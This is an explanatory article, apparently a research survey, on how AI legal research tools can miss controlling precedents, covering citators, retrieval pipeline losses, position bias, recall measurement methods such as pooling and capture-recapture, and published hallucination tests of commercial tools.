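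In Bacellar's example, *Dobbs* supersedes *Roe*, which works because *Dobbs* overruled what *Casey* had left of *Roe*. *Casey* is harder to record because it discarded only some of *Roe*'s rules. If the database records that *Casey* superseded *Roe*, a search in 2000 would treat all of *Roe* as overruled, but without any entry the search would present the discarded rules as current. The database therefore has to link individual holdings instead of whole opinions.

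The same problem can make a safety filter remove a case the lawyer needs. Suppose the Connecticut Supreme Court overruled the 2009 decision in 2018, but only on how to calculate damages for a burst pipe. A citator would rightly give the 2009 decision its most serious flag. A research tool that deletes every decision with that flag would remove the controlling authority on notice, even though that part of the decision still stands. It would be safer to keep the decision and tell the model which point the court later rejected.

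Looking up later decisions by case name has a related weakness. The 2009 decision now has two lines of later cases, one about damages and one about notice. Bacellar proves a limit for systems that see only the shared subject key and the dates:

chance of success ≤ chance of finding the anchor × 1/κ

Here κ is the number of separate lines of authority under the same key. The limit applies in the worst case, where nothing in the key or the dates distinguishes those lines. If the first search finds the 2009 decision 90% of the time and there are two lines, the system's guaranteed success rate is at most 45%. Picking the newest decision under the key might return the 2018 ruling on damages, which has nothing to do with text messages. Reading the opinions, or labelling each link with the point of law it concerns, can raise the limit.

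### Filevine's citator and Legora's plans

In September 2026 two legal software companies presented AI citators as an answer to some of these problems. Filevine had announced its citator in June and began promoting it in earnest at the start of September. Legora announced on 14 September that it would build one.

A Filevine user highlights a passage in an opinion, and the software checks only that passage. It follows the citation graph and separately searches for later opinions with similar reasoning. Language models then read the most likely candidates and write a report on how each one treats the highlighted rule, with a rating of how serious any conflict is. Rizner told TechBuzz that one analysis can take tens of thousands of calls to language models.

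Unlike the Hartford search, the second search uses similarity to compare one statement of a legal rule with others, so the client's facts no longer skew the results towards heating and text messages. It can also find a conflict between two decisions that never cite each other, which a citation graph alone can't reveal. A model then reads both texts, so the similarity score is only needed to list candidates.

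The performance figures come from Filevine's own small tests. The company looked for opinions in which a court said that one earlier decision had overruled another. Its tool found about 94% of the overrulings that Westlaw and Lexis agreed on. For cases where the overruling decision never mentioned the older case, the company reports that its tool found 99% to 100% of the overrulings, while the established citators found almost none.

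Those last figures may overstate the tool's ability. The test included only overrulings that a later court had stated explicitly. If that court's opinion was in the collection, the tool could have found the answer there without having to detect the conflict. Conflicts that no court has yet pointed out are likely to be harder to detect. The reported figures also cover only recall, so a tool that wrongly flagged many decisions could still score well. In July Filevine promised a broader benchmark covering all fifty states and the federal courts.

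A separate Filevine evaluation tested the company's tool for checking citations in briefs, not the citator, on 68 court matters with suspected AI errors. Ambrogi had not tried either product when the Legal Tech Monitor article appeared.

Checking one passage at a time suits partial overruling, but it means a lawyer who highlights the rule about the letter might not learn that a higher court reversed the same decision on damages. Rizner confirmed that this could happen. Filevine's chief executive thought that highlighting the whole opinion would probably reveal the reversal, but the company had not tested this. The collection, which comes mainly from CourtListener, also contains no statutes or regulations yet. If a legislature has replaced a rule, the tool can detect this only from an opinion that mentions the change.

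Legora has published less detail. It promises a "full ontology of law", a map of how legal sources relate, and a citator (Artificial Lawyer (2026)). According to Legora's *The full picture of current law*, its agent uses the map to read statutes alongside the cases that interpret them and to weigh sources by authority. The map could account for the court hierarchy that Bacellar's relation leaves out, but the company's description is not evidence of how well it works. Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'* reports that Legora is also hiring a team of lawyers as editors, so its citator will rely partly on the kind of human labour that built Shepard's.

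## What does the model do with an incomplete set of cases?

Suppose the tool in the Hartford example keeps twelve results instead of ten, so that the 2009 decision reaches the language model as the last result. The answer may still leave it out. The tool may shorten the material to fit a limit, and the model then has to summarise each decision, deal with any conflicts and attach citations.

### From search results to a written answer

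The average decision in Zhao and colleagues' Canadian collection is roughly 10,000 tokens long, so twelve whole decisions would take up about 120,000. Many models accept that much, and *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) names three that accept more than a million. But a tool may set a lower limit to save money, and fill it from the top of the list. If the limit falls after the eleventh passage, the tool finds the 2009 decision but then discards it. *RAGExplorer* (2026), which presents software for diagnosing RAG systems, distinguishes this failure from ranking evidence too low and from the model not using evidence it received.

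Raising the limit has drawbacks. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that keeping more results gave the model the necessary evidence more often, but answers were best at a moderate number of results. In the synthetic tests of *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), a piece of evidence helped less inside a long text than on its own. On more realistic questions that required several pieces of evidence, however, models often did better with the full text than with search results, apparently because the search had missed something. Legal questions often require several pieces too, so a longer input may be worthwhile despite these drawbacks.

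Some systems condense the passages before the model writes. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) describes a design in which one component removes whatever does not contribute to the answer from each document. Another removes repetition across documents and groups the rest by the part of the question it addresses. Condensing is risky for the 2009 decision because a summary of the whole opinion might mention only the burst pipe and the damages. Even if the first component receives the right chunk, it has to identify a rule from a dispute about a pipe as relevant to a dispute about heating, which the ranking failed to do.

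If the rule survives, the model has two conflicting Connecticut decisions. It should follow the Appellate Court and explain that the trial judge in 2023 overlooked the rule. To do so, it has to keep track of which court decided what, and Zhao and colleagues found errors of this kind. One answer presented the minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov* as the majority's. Another attributed a British Columbia Supreme Court decision to the courts of Yukon, where the question came from, although the model had received the correct court and province. With a similar error in the Hartford example, the model would present the Massachusetts decision as Connecticut law.

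Finally, the model attaches citations. Zhao and colleagues instructed their models to copy the citation from the top of each passage and to leave out paragraph and page numbers. Copying makes it harder for the model to invent a citation, but without those numbers a reader has to search the whole decision to check a claim. The model can also attach the wrong citation. In one answer, it made a correct statement about tweets but cited a decision that never mentions them, although another retrieved decision discussed them at length.

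### Does a passage's position matter?

In 2023, researchers reported that models often overlooked information in the middle of a long input, an effect called "lost in the middle". GPT-3.5's score could drop by more than 20 points when the relevant document was there. If current models still do this, they are more likely to overlook a controlling authority ranked sixth of twelve, even if every earlier step kept it.

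The position of a document now has only a small effect on accuracy in at least one kind of test. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a question with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. In English, accuracy varied between the best and worst positions by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and by 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. Most models still did slightly better when the document came first or last. Extended reasoning before answering made accuracy more even across positions.

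The other 19 documents, though, were irrelevant ones chosen at random, unlike search results. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used material that was easier to confuse, placing a school mathematics problem among other problems given without solutions. It compared accuracy with the target problem in the middle and at the end. For four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accuracy was 16 to 56 points lower in the middle. When the surrounding problems came with solutions, the gap was at most 6 points for three of the four, even in the longest inputs. In an earlier round with five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched an answer to one of the surrounding problems.

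Neither test is close to legal research. Zhang and colleagues moved the question, whereas a research tool can always put the question last, so only the order of the decisions varies. But twelve decisions about tenants and notice resemble each other much more than Li and colleagues' random documents do, so the figure of 2.1 points may be too optimistic for law. Other results also vary with the task. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found no loss in the middle when Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions. *MGAL* (2026) found a loss in tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. According to *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), this loss disappears as the input approaches the maximum length a model accepts.

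Order may matter more when sources conflict. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models act as judges and reversed the order of the two sides' arguments. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. If the order of court decisions has a similar effect, the Hartford answer could depend on whether the 2009 decision comes before or after the 2023 one.

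Extended reasoning also seems to help with conflicting documents. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning than without it. Without it, the model failed to compare or reconcile documents that disagreed in 38% of these questions. In another 28%, it cited documents but left out the most relevant one.

### How small losses add up

A controlling authority can be lost at any stage from the database to the finished answer. The table traces 1,000 controlling cases through five stages, and all its percentages are invented.

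| Stage | Share kept | Cases remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The databases hold the case | 98% | 980 |
| Duplicate removal keeps it | 95% | 931 |
| Search, ranking and cut-off keep it | 85% | 791 |
| Shortening and summarising keep it | 90% | 712 |
| The model uses it in the answer | 90% | 641 |

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.64

Each stage loses at most 15% of the cases it receives, but together the stages lose more than a third of all cases before the answer. Even if the model at the last stage lost none, only 71% would reach the answer.

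The multiplication is exact if each percentage is measured on the cases that survived the earlier stages. If a tester instead measures every stage separately on all 1,000 cases, multiplying the results assumes independence, meaning that a case that survives one stage is no more likely than any other to survive the next. This assumption is doubtful, because a rule in two paragraphs of an opinion about something else is likely to rank low and is also easy to lose in a summary. If the stages tend to lose the same cases, more than 64% survive, up to 85%, the rate of the weakest stage. If each stage loses different cases, the losses add up to 42% and 58% survive.

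The stages also affect each other, since each one works on the output of the one before. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) tested software that locates the faulty stage of a RAG system from its records. Of the software's individual checks, only the one that follows the necessary information from the search to the answer made a significant difference on both test sets. For legal research, this suggests tracing known controlling cases through the whole system instead of testing each stage alone.

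Real rates may be very different from the invented ones. The 85% for search and ranking may be too high, since the best configuration in the Canadian test found only 46% of the correct decisions in its first ten results, although that figure covers all relevant decisions, not just controlling ones. The 90% for the last stage may be too low for the strongest models. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on questions about long documents with charts and other visual material, giving them either exactly the right pages or the top three search results. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with the search results when those included every page needed, but 35 to 39 points lower when a needed page was missing.

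Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 26 and 20 points, respectively, even when they had every necessary page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

### When the controlling precedent is missing

A model that does not receive the controlling authority might still supply it from its training. *Judgement Day* (Murugapandian, 2026), a conference talk, reports an experiment in which retrieved text seemed to stop models from doing this. The experiment used 239 questions from *LegalBench* (2023), a public collection of legal reasoning tests. Of these, 94 were on hearsay, 95 on trademarks and 50 on whether a court has power over a particular defendant. Murugapandian programmed the search to return the relevant statute or rule but withhold the controlling precedent. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question in the role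 of three different kinds of judge, once with the retrieved text and once without it, for a total of 4,302 trials.

The models' accuracy fell from 87% without retrieved text to 78% with it. It fell by 21 points on hearsay, from 77% to 56%, and by 2 points on court jurisdiction. It did not change on trademarks, where no precedent overrides the statute. Hearsay accounts for about 95% of the overall fall, but Murugapandian had written in an earlier blog post, *Reasoning Over Recall*, that the models did worse on all three tasks.

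The blog post calls the 87% "ensemble accuracy", which suggests that it combines the three models' answers, perhaps by majority vote. It can't be their average, because each model scored lower, between 81% and 86%. The individual models lost 6 to 9 points.

Murugapandian explains the result with *Crawford v. Washington*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision. US federal courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and used in court to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits some hearsay, such as "excited utterances" made under the stress of a startling event. *Crawford* limits this in criminal trials, because the Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Suppose a robbery victim, still in shock, gives the police a formal statement but does not appear at the trial. Rule 803 might admit the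 statement, but *Crawford* would generally bar it unless the defendant had an earlier chance to question the victim.

Murugapandian reports that the models applied *Crawford* from training when they had no retrieved text, but applied only Rule 803 when they were given it. Murugapandian calls this "statutory myopia".

The test questions do not fit this explanation. The hearsay task in *LegalBench* tests only whether a piece of evidence meets the definition of hearsay, and it leaves out the exceptions by design. A statement covered by Rule 803 still counts as hearsay, and the correct answer is the same whether or not *Crawford* would exclude the statement. *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"*, another of Murugapandian's posts, instead describes the task as deciding whether evidence is admissible.

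A simpler explanation is that models given the text of Rule 803 answered "not hearsay" because the statement seemed to fall under an exception. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a similar mistake on the same *LegalBench* task. Its written instructions had to be revised to explain that a statement can fall under an exception and still be hearsay. If so, the new errors should be concentrated in the 41 hearsay questions whose correct answer is "yes", which could be checked against the individual results.

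The experiment also had no condition in which the models received both Rule 803 and *Crawford*, so it cannot separate the effect of the missing precedent from the effect of the added text. Murugapandian reviewed 25 of the hearsay failures and found that in 40% of them the retrieved text was not relevant enough. According to the talk, deliberate withholding is an artificial worst case, and the experiment covered only 3 of *LegalBench*'s 162 tasks and included no formal statistical tests. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

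The remaining evidence suggests that a genuine, relevant legal text can make answers worse. The role the model was instructed to play also seemed to matter. The largest fall, 12.1 points, came from DeepSeek R1 as a judge who follows the wording of the law strictly, and the smallest, 3.8 points, came from Gemini as a judge who puts real-world consequences first.

Research tools may discourage models from using their training. Zhao and colleagues told their models to use only the retrieved passages and "very general legal knowledge". This should reduce invented cases, but a model that follows the instruction will also leave out a famous precedent that the search missed. The instruction would probably make little difference for the 2009 decision, because a model is much less likely to have learned an obscure state ruling than *Crawford*. The same instructions told the models to point out gaps,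 but that would not help in Hartford either, because the ten original results do cover notice by text message.

### Well-supported answers from the wrong cases

Zhao and colleagues also measured how the choice of cases affects the answer. They compared answers based on the system's own search results with answers based only on decisions that the law students and paralegal had selected. They split each answer into single claims and had a language model check every claim twice, once against the documents the answering model had received and once against an answer that the students and paralegal had approved.

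| Model | Claims supported by the documents: selected decisions | Own search | Claims matching the approved answer: selected decisions | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 77% | 58% | 43% |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 80% | 74% | 63% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 (small version) | 75% | 71% | 58% | 42% |

When the models worked from the system's own search results instead of the right cases, the share of claims that matched the approved answer fell by 14 to 16 points, but the share supported by the documents fell by only 2 to 5 points. A reader who checks each claim against its source would so notice little difference between an answer based on the right cases and one based on others. Some of the mismatch is harmless, because different decisions can support an equally good answer. The models also wrote far more than the students and paralegal did. Qwen's answers averaged 14,685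 characters, compared with 3,884 for the approved ones, and many of the extra claims were irrelevant or too detailed.

The paper's abstract gives the share of unsupported claims as 8% to 29%, but its introduction gives it as 20% or more. In the results, 20% to 29% of claims had no support in the documents, which matches the introduction. The 8% is a rough lower estimate of real hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues reviewed two samples of 25 unsupported claims and found that many were harmless, such as introductory sentences that the checking model had marked as unsupported. About 40% of Gemini's sample and 58% of Gemma's were real errors. Multiplying each share by the same model's rate of unsupported claims gives about 9% and 12%, so 8% is slightly low even as a minimum, though the samples are too small for a precise figure.

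In one of the genuine errors, the answer cited a decision for the opposite of what it said. The decision, a long one at the start of the input, stated that solicitor-client privilege prevented a certain disclosure. Other answers changed "shall not" to "may not", or applied the test for one kind of privilege to another because both appeared in the same decision.

Neither measure penalises omissions. An answer that made one correct claim and left out every other authority in the approved answer would score 100% on both.

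## How can recall be measured when nobody has the full list?

A tester can't calculate recall without knowing how many relevant decisions the database contains, and a searcher sees only the ones that were found. Precision is easier to measure because anyone can read the results and mark the irrelevant ones. A lawyer who reads ten good results knows that precision is high but can't tell from them how many relevant decisions the search missed.

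### 75% believed, 20% found

The best-known measurement of this gap comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which tested IBM's full-text search software, STAIRS, on just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The documents were litigation files, such as letters, memos and minutes of meetings, rather than case law. A company was using them to defend itself against a $237 million claim, which *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified as a dispute over the construction of the San Francisco area's BART rail system.

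The two lawyers leading the defence wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into searches and sent the results to the lawyers, who graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyers could ask for more searches as often as necessary, and work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied with the results. This meant the lawyer believed the results contained more than 75% of the relevant documents, which the lawyers had chosen as the minimum they needed for the defence.

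The researchers then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of manageable size would have contained very few of those documents. The researchers instead sampled where missed documents were likely to be. If a search had required four terms, they looked at documents containing three of the four, then two, then one. Each combination of terms formed a separate group, so a search with *n* terms produced 2ⁿ − 2 groups, or 14 for four terms. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results.

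The researchers scored 40 requests and used the other 11 to check the method. Average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%, with recall on single requests ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% is a maximum because the researchers never sampled the rest of the database, including documents with none of the search terms. They thought they might have found less than half of the missing documents.

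The main cause was differences in vocabulary. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" with relevant names. But people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more words and phrases that led to relevant documents.

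Requiring several terms at once lowered recall further. Suppose a searcher thinks of a given term 70% of the time, and a relevant document contains it 70% of the time. If five such terms are independent, the chance that a search requiring all five finds the document is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%. But searchers needed several terms because some single words returned over 10,000 documents.

It seems to have mattered little who did the searching. When the lawyers ran five of the requests themselves, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Neither group had reason to suspect that they were missing much, since most of what they saw was relevant. Blair attributes their confidence to what the researcher Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance" in 1960, the impression that little remains hidden when a search finds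 plenty of material.

Salton (1986), in a reply that Blair quotes, objected that such recall was typical of working systems and represented a high level of performance. Even if he was right, the lawyers were still wrong about how much they had found.

The 20% figure should not be applied to current legal research tools, because judges use more uniform language than engineers writing to each other, and dense retrieval can connect synonyms that STAIRS could not. The study's method is still relevant, and so is its warning that a tester who makes little effort to find missed documents will find few of them and report high recall. According to Blair, IBM claimed that its internal studies had shown recall of 80% to 90% for the same software.

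### Three scores for one ranked list

Most tests of legal search avoid hunting for missed documents. They start from a gold set, a list of documents that the test treats as the correct results, and compare the system's ranking with it. Three measures are common:

- Recall@k is the share of the gold set that appears in the first *k* results.
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks only at the first correct result. If it is in position *r*, the question scores 1/*r*, and MRR is the average over all questions.
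- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) gives credit for every correct result, with less credit further down the list.

The formula for the third is:

DCG@k = sum over positions i from 1 to k of gainᵢ ÷ log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k ÷ DCG@k of the best possible ranking

In the simplest version, the gain is 1 for a correct result and 0 for any other.

Suppose the gold set for the Hartford question contains four decisions: the trial court's 2023 ruling, the Massachusetts decision, the unpublished 2015 ruling that applied the letter rule, and the controlling 2009 decision. A search returns the 2023 ruling first, the Massachusetts decision third and the 2015 ruling fifth, with irrelevant cases second and fourth. It misses the 2009 decision.

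Recall@5 is 3/4, or 75%. The reciprocal rank is 1 because the first result is correct. DCG is 1 + 0.5 + 0.387 = 1.887. Ranking all four decisions at the top would give the maximum DCG of 2.562, so nDCG@5 is 0.74.

Suppose a second search returns the 2009 decision in first place and misses the 2023 ruling, with everything else unchanged. This is a far better result for the tenant's lawyer, but all three scores stay the same.

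The two searches score differently only when relevance is graded. If the tester gives the 2009 decision a gain of 3 and the others a gain of 1, the best possible DCG rises to 4.562.

| Search | Recall@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG@5 | nDCG@5, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the controlling 2009 decision | 75% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Misses the 2023 trial court ruling | 75% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

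The gain of 3 is arbitrary, and someone has to choose which decisions receive it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they largely ignored the court's rank and the decision's age in their Canadian test.

MRR is the least useful of the three for measuring completeness. The best configuration in the Canadian test had an MRR of 0.661, so a correct decision was usually at or near the top, yet its first ten results contained only 46% of the correct decisions. Recall@10 cannot reach 100% when a question has more than ten correct decisions. Some questions in the test had as many as 23, and for those even a perfect system could not exceed 43%.

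*CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims against precedents, gives a system credit for a correct verdict only if its recall of the listed precedents reaches a threshold. The rationale is that research missing most of the controlling precedents is useless. This rule stops a lucky guess from scoring, but unless the threshold is 100%, a system can still pass while missing the precedent that decides the matter.

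### Gold sets made from citations

All of these scores depend on the gold set. The easiest way to build a large one is to take a real opinion, hide its citations and treat the cited cases as the correct answers.

In *CLERC*, Hou, Weller and colleagues (2024) tested whether a search of US federal case law could find a cited case from the text around its citation. Each query is the 300 words around a citation, without the sentence that contains it. BM25 placed the cited case in its first 1,000 results for only 48% of the queries, and the best model they trained on such data reached 69%. Only the cited case counts as correct, so a search that misses it scores zero even if it finds five other good authorities for the same point.

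COLIEE uses the same approach. *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), the paper by this year's winning team, describes the correct answers as the "noticed cases", which the court originally cited to support its decision.

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) turned 1,000 recent US opinions into short questions a lawyer might ask. For one of the main tasks, the gold set is the list of citations in the opinion behind the question. They tested 21 language models without giving them a database, and none scored above 7 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall.

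That score is weak evidence about RAG, because the test is designed to measure what models remember. The score also depends partly on the gold set. One question is what a lawyer in New Jersey should cite for a passenger after police searched a car without a warrant. The reference list has at least 13 citations, and a good answer could leave out several of them or include others. Chen and colleagues warn that the authorities on their lists are not the only relevant ones.

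The same problem affects their "misleading answer rate", the share of low-scoring answers that named a specific case instead of admitting uncertainty. This rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models, but some of the cases named may have been real and relevant but absent from the opinion. Reviewers classified a sample of the unlisted citations as nonexistent, wrongly cited, real but irrelevant, or real and potentially relevant. The researchers do not report how many fell into each group, so the share of answers counted as misleading that truly were is unknown.

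A more serious problem with using citations to measure completeness is that a court can miss a controlling case. In 2023 the Hartford judge overlooked the 2009 decision because neither side had cited it. A gold set built from the 2023 opinion would omit that decision, and a system that found it would score lower on precision. Courts also cite cases to distinguish or reject them, so a cited case may not be good law.

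*LegalPincite* (2026), a test collection that takes most of its citations from the European Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, notes that a few relevant sources are usually enough for a court. Even a careful court therefore has no reason to cite every relevant source. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, since judges may have searched EUR-Lex and cited whatever it ranked first. A test based on their citations would then partly measure how closely a new system reproduces EUR-Lex's rankings.

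Citation lists also favour often-cited cases. Liu, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law*, ranked judgments of the European Court of Human Rights by how often earlier judgments had cited them, ignoring the question. The first 1,000 results contained 39% of the correct cases, whereas a random selection would have contained less than 10%. Adding citation counts to BM25 raised its recall@1000 from 62% to 71%. Age also matters in the COLIEE data, where Alshehri and colleagues found that 82% of citations were to cases between one and 15 years old. A system that learns these patterns will do well on the test but will tend to rank low an old, seldom-cited decision that still binds the court.

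Some systems also index the passages in which other courts describe a decision. This can help find a case whose own text uses different words from the query, but a test may accidentally include descriptions written after the query case, which no research tool could have used at the time. In the European data, Liu and colleagues traced 14.9% of the apparent improvement over BM25 to citations not known to predate the query.

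### Lists made by people

Experts can avoid some of these problems by searching for the answers themselves, but their lists depend on how much time they have. The law students in the Canadian test needed two to three hours for eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes each. They were told to use no more than ten sources, a limit that Zhao and colleagues later lifted, and to avoid excessively long documents where possible. Those rules are sensible for paid work on a budget, but they make it less likely that a list will include a case like the 2009 decision, whose rule takes up two paragraphs of a long opinion on damages.

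A tester could measure recall exactly, apart from disagreements about what counts as relevant, by having people judge every document in a closed collection for every question. But the Canadian test has 532 questions and 1,117 documents, so this would require 594,244 judgements. At one minute each, they would take about 9,900 hours, or almost five years of full-time work, and properly reading a 7,550-word decision takes longer than a minute.

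Labelling every document is therefore practical only for small collections, where search is easier. Blair and Maron attributed the optimistic findings of two earlier studies of full-text search to their small collections, which had fewer than 760 documents. In a larger database, a search has to be narrower to return a manageable number of results, and narrowing it excludes relevant documents.

Pooling is a compromise in which the tester runs several systems on the same question, combines their top results and has people judge only those. This finds relevant decisions that no single expert or system would have found. Nobody judges the decisions that every system ranked low or missed, and the test usually treats them as irrelevant. If all the systems rank by similarity to the question, they may all leave the 2009 decision out of the pool.

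### What happened when experts looked again

Zhao and colleagues used a small version of pooling to check their gold set. They chose 30 questions and had the experts judge the documents that the four best configurations had retrieved. The researchers added any unlisted documents the experts considered relevant to the gold set, then recalculated the scores.

nDCG rose substantially, but recall fell for most of the configurations. The researchers call the fall surprising and say little about its cause. It is what one would expect if each configuration had found only some of the newly added documents.

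Suppose the original gold set has six decisions and one system's top ten contains three of them, in positions 2, 5 and 9. Recall@10 is 50%. The experts then judge the results of all four systems and add eight decisions to the gold set. The first system had found three of the eight, in positions 1, 3 and 4. It now has six correct results instead of three, but the gold set has grown from six to 14:

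recall@10 before = 3 ÷ 6 = 50%

recall@10 after = 6 ÷ 14 = 43%

A system's recall falls whenever it has found a smaller share of the new decisions than of the old ones. Here it found 3/8 of the new ones and 1/2 of the old ones.

The same change raises nDCG from 0.40 to 0.72 because three results near the top of the list now earn credit. The best possible DCG also rises, but only until all ten places are full, so the last four of the 14 decisions don't affect it. In contrast, every added decision increases the denominator of recall.

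Zhao and colleagues conclude that automatic scores underestimate how good the systems are. This is fair for the quality of the results, since the original gold set penalised documents that were in fact relevant. But the fall in recall means that the original gold set had made most of the configurations look more complete than they were. Even the new recall figures are probably too high, because the experts judged only what four systems had retrieved and did not search for decisions that all four had missed.

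The order of the systems barely changed, with one pair trading places on each measure. An incomplete gold set may therefore be adequate for choosing between similar systems, even if it cannot show how much any of them misses. The check covered only 30 questions, though, and verifying the retrieved documents took the experts over an hour per question on average, longer than compiling the original lists.

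### Estimating the total from two searches

A tester can also estimate the number of missing decisions without listing them. Capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals, compares two independent searches. Suppose search A finds 40 relevant decisions and search B finds 30, with 20 in common. A has found 20 of B's 30, or two thirds. If A also finds two thirds of all relevant decisions, its 40 decisions imply a total of 60:

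estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The two searches together found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different decisions, so their combined recall is about 50/60, or 83%.

The overlap depends partly on chance. A common approximation for the standard error of the total is:

√(40 × 30 × (40 − 20) × (30 − 20) ÷ 20³) = √30 ≈ 5.5

This gives a 95% range of roughly 49 to 71 relevant decisions. The searches have already found 50, so the lower end rises to 50, which puts combined recall between about 70% and 100%.

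That range assumes that the searches are independent and that every relevant decision is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 120 relevant decisions. Sixty share facts or vocabulary with the question, and the other 60 resemble the 2009 decision, so neither search can find them. Among the first 60, A finds two thirds and B independently finds half, which again gives counts of 40 and 30 with an overlap of 20. The estimated total is still 60 and the apparent recall is still 83%, but true recall is 50/120, or 42%. The 95% range does not include the true total, and the error can't be detected from the three counts alone.

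Even partial blind spots can inflate the recall estimate if the two searches share them. When decisions that are hard for one search to find are also hard for the other, the results overlap more than chance would predict, which makes the estimated total too small. Two products that run on the same data and rank by similar embeddings are therefore a poor choice for this method. A keyword search and a search that follows citations would be better, though both may still miss an obscure decision that few courts have cited.

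The estimate can also be too high. If the tester fails to recognise five of the 20 shared decisions as the same case, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimated total rises to 80. Searches that tend to find different kinds of decisions also raise the estimate, because they overlap less than independent searches would.

### Sampling what the search rejected

The other method is to read some of the decisions that the search did not return. Suppose a search finds 50 relevant decisions and rejects 100,000 others. A lawyer reads a random sample of 1,000 rejected decisions and finds two that are relevant. That is 0.2%, which implies about 200 missed decisions among the 100,000:

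estimated recall = 50 ÷ (50 + 200) = 20%

This method doesn't depend on a second search, so shared blind spots cannot distort it. The 2009 decision is as likely to enter the sample as any other rejected decision. But an estimate based on only two decisions is very imprecise. The 95% range for the number of missed decisions is about 24 to 720, so recall could be anywhere between 6% and 67%.

Even if none of the 1,000 sampled decisions were relevant, there could still be about 300 relevant ones among the 100,000, which would put recall as low as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 90%, the lawyer would have to read almost 40,000 rejected decisions and find no relevant ones.

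Blair and Maron reduced this work by sampling only where missed documents were likely to be. In the Hartford example, a search might require "heating", "text message", "rent" and "notice". The 2009 decision contains only the last two, so it falls into one of the six groups of documents that contain exactly two of the four terms, and a sample from that group could find it. The estimate doesn't cover documents outside the chosen groups, so their recall figures are maximums.

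For controlling authorities, a tester can instead narrow the sample by court. Suppose only 3,000 of the 100,000 rejected decisions come from courts whose rulings bind the Hartford judge. If a lawyer reads a random 1,000 of those and finds nothing relevant, the 95% upper limit on missed decisions is seven, compared with about 300 for a sample of the same size drawn from all 100,000. One of those seven could still be the decision the tenant's lawyer needs. Reading all 3,000 would settle the question for that one search.

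## How complete are current systems when tested?

Most early tests of legal research tools checked whether the answer was correct, because finding out what a search missed takes much more reading. Tests that come closer to measuring completeness are more recent and cover few of the commercial products that lawyers use.

### Tests of accuracy in 2024 and 2025

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI belongs to Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, and searches only practical guidance from the company's lawyers. The researchers registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they could not later select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and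 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and gave accurate, properly cited answers to 65%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% and was accurate on about 42%. Its answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

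The study's "incomplete" category covers refusals, irrelevant replies and answers without citations. It does not measure missing authorities. Ask Practical Law AI had the highest rate of incomplete answers, over 60%, because its guidance documents did not cover many of the questions.

Some answers were wrong even though the tool had cited the controlling case. Lexis+ AI described a California decision on vehicle searches, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* had overturned it. Westlaw's tool attributed the holding of a Ninth Circuit panel to the full court, which had overruled the panel. Another of its answers stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. The tools also confused a party's argument with the court's ruling.

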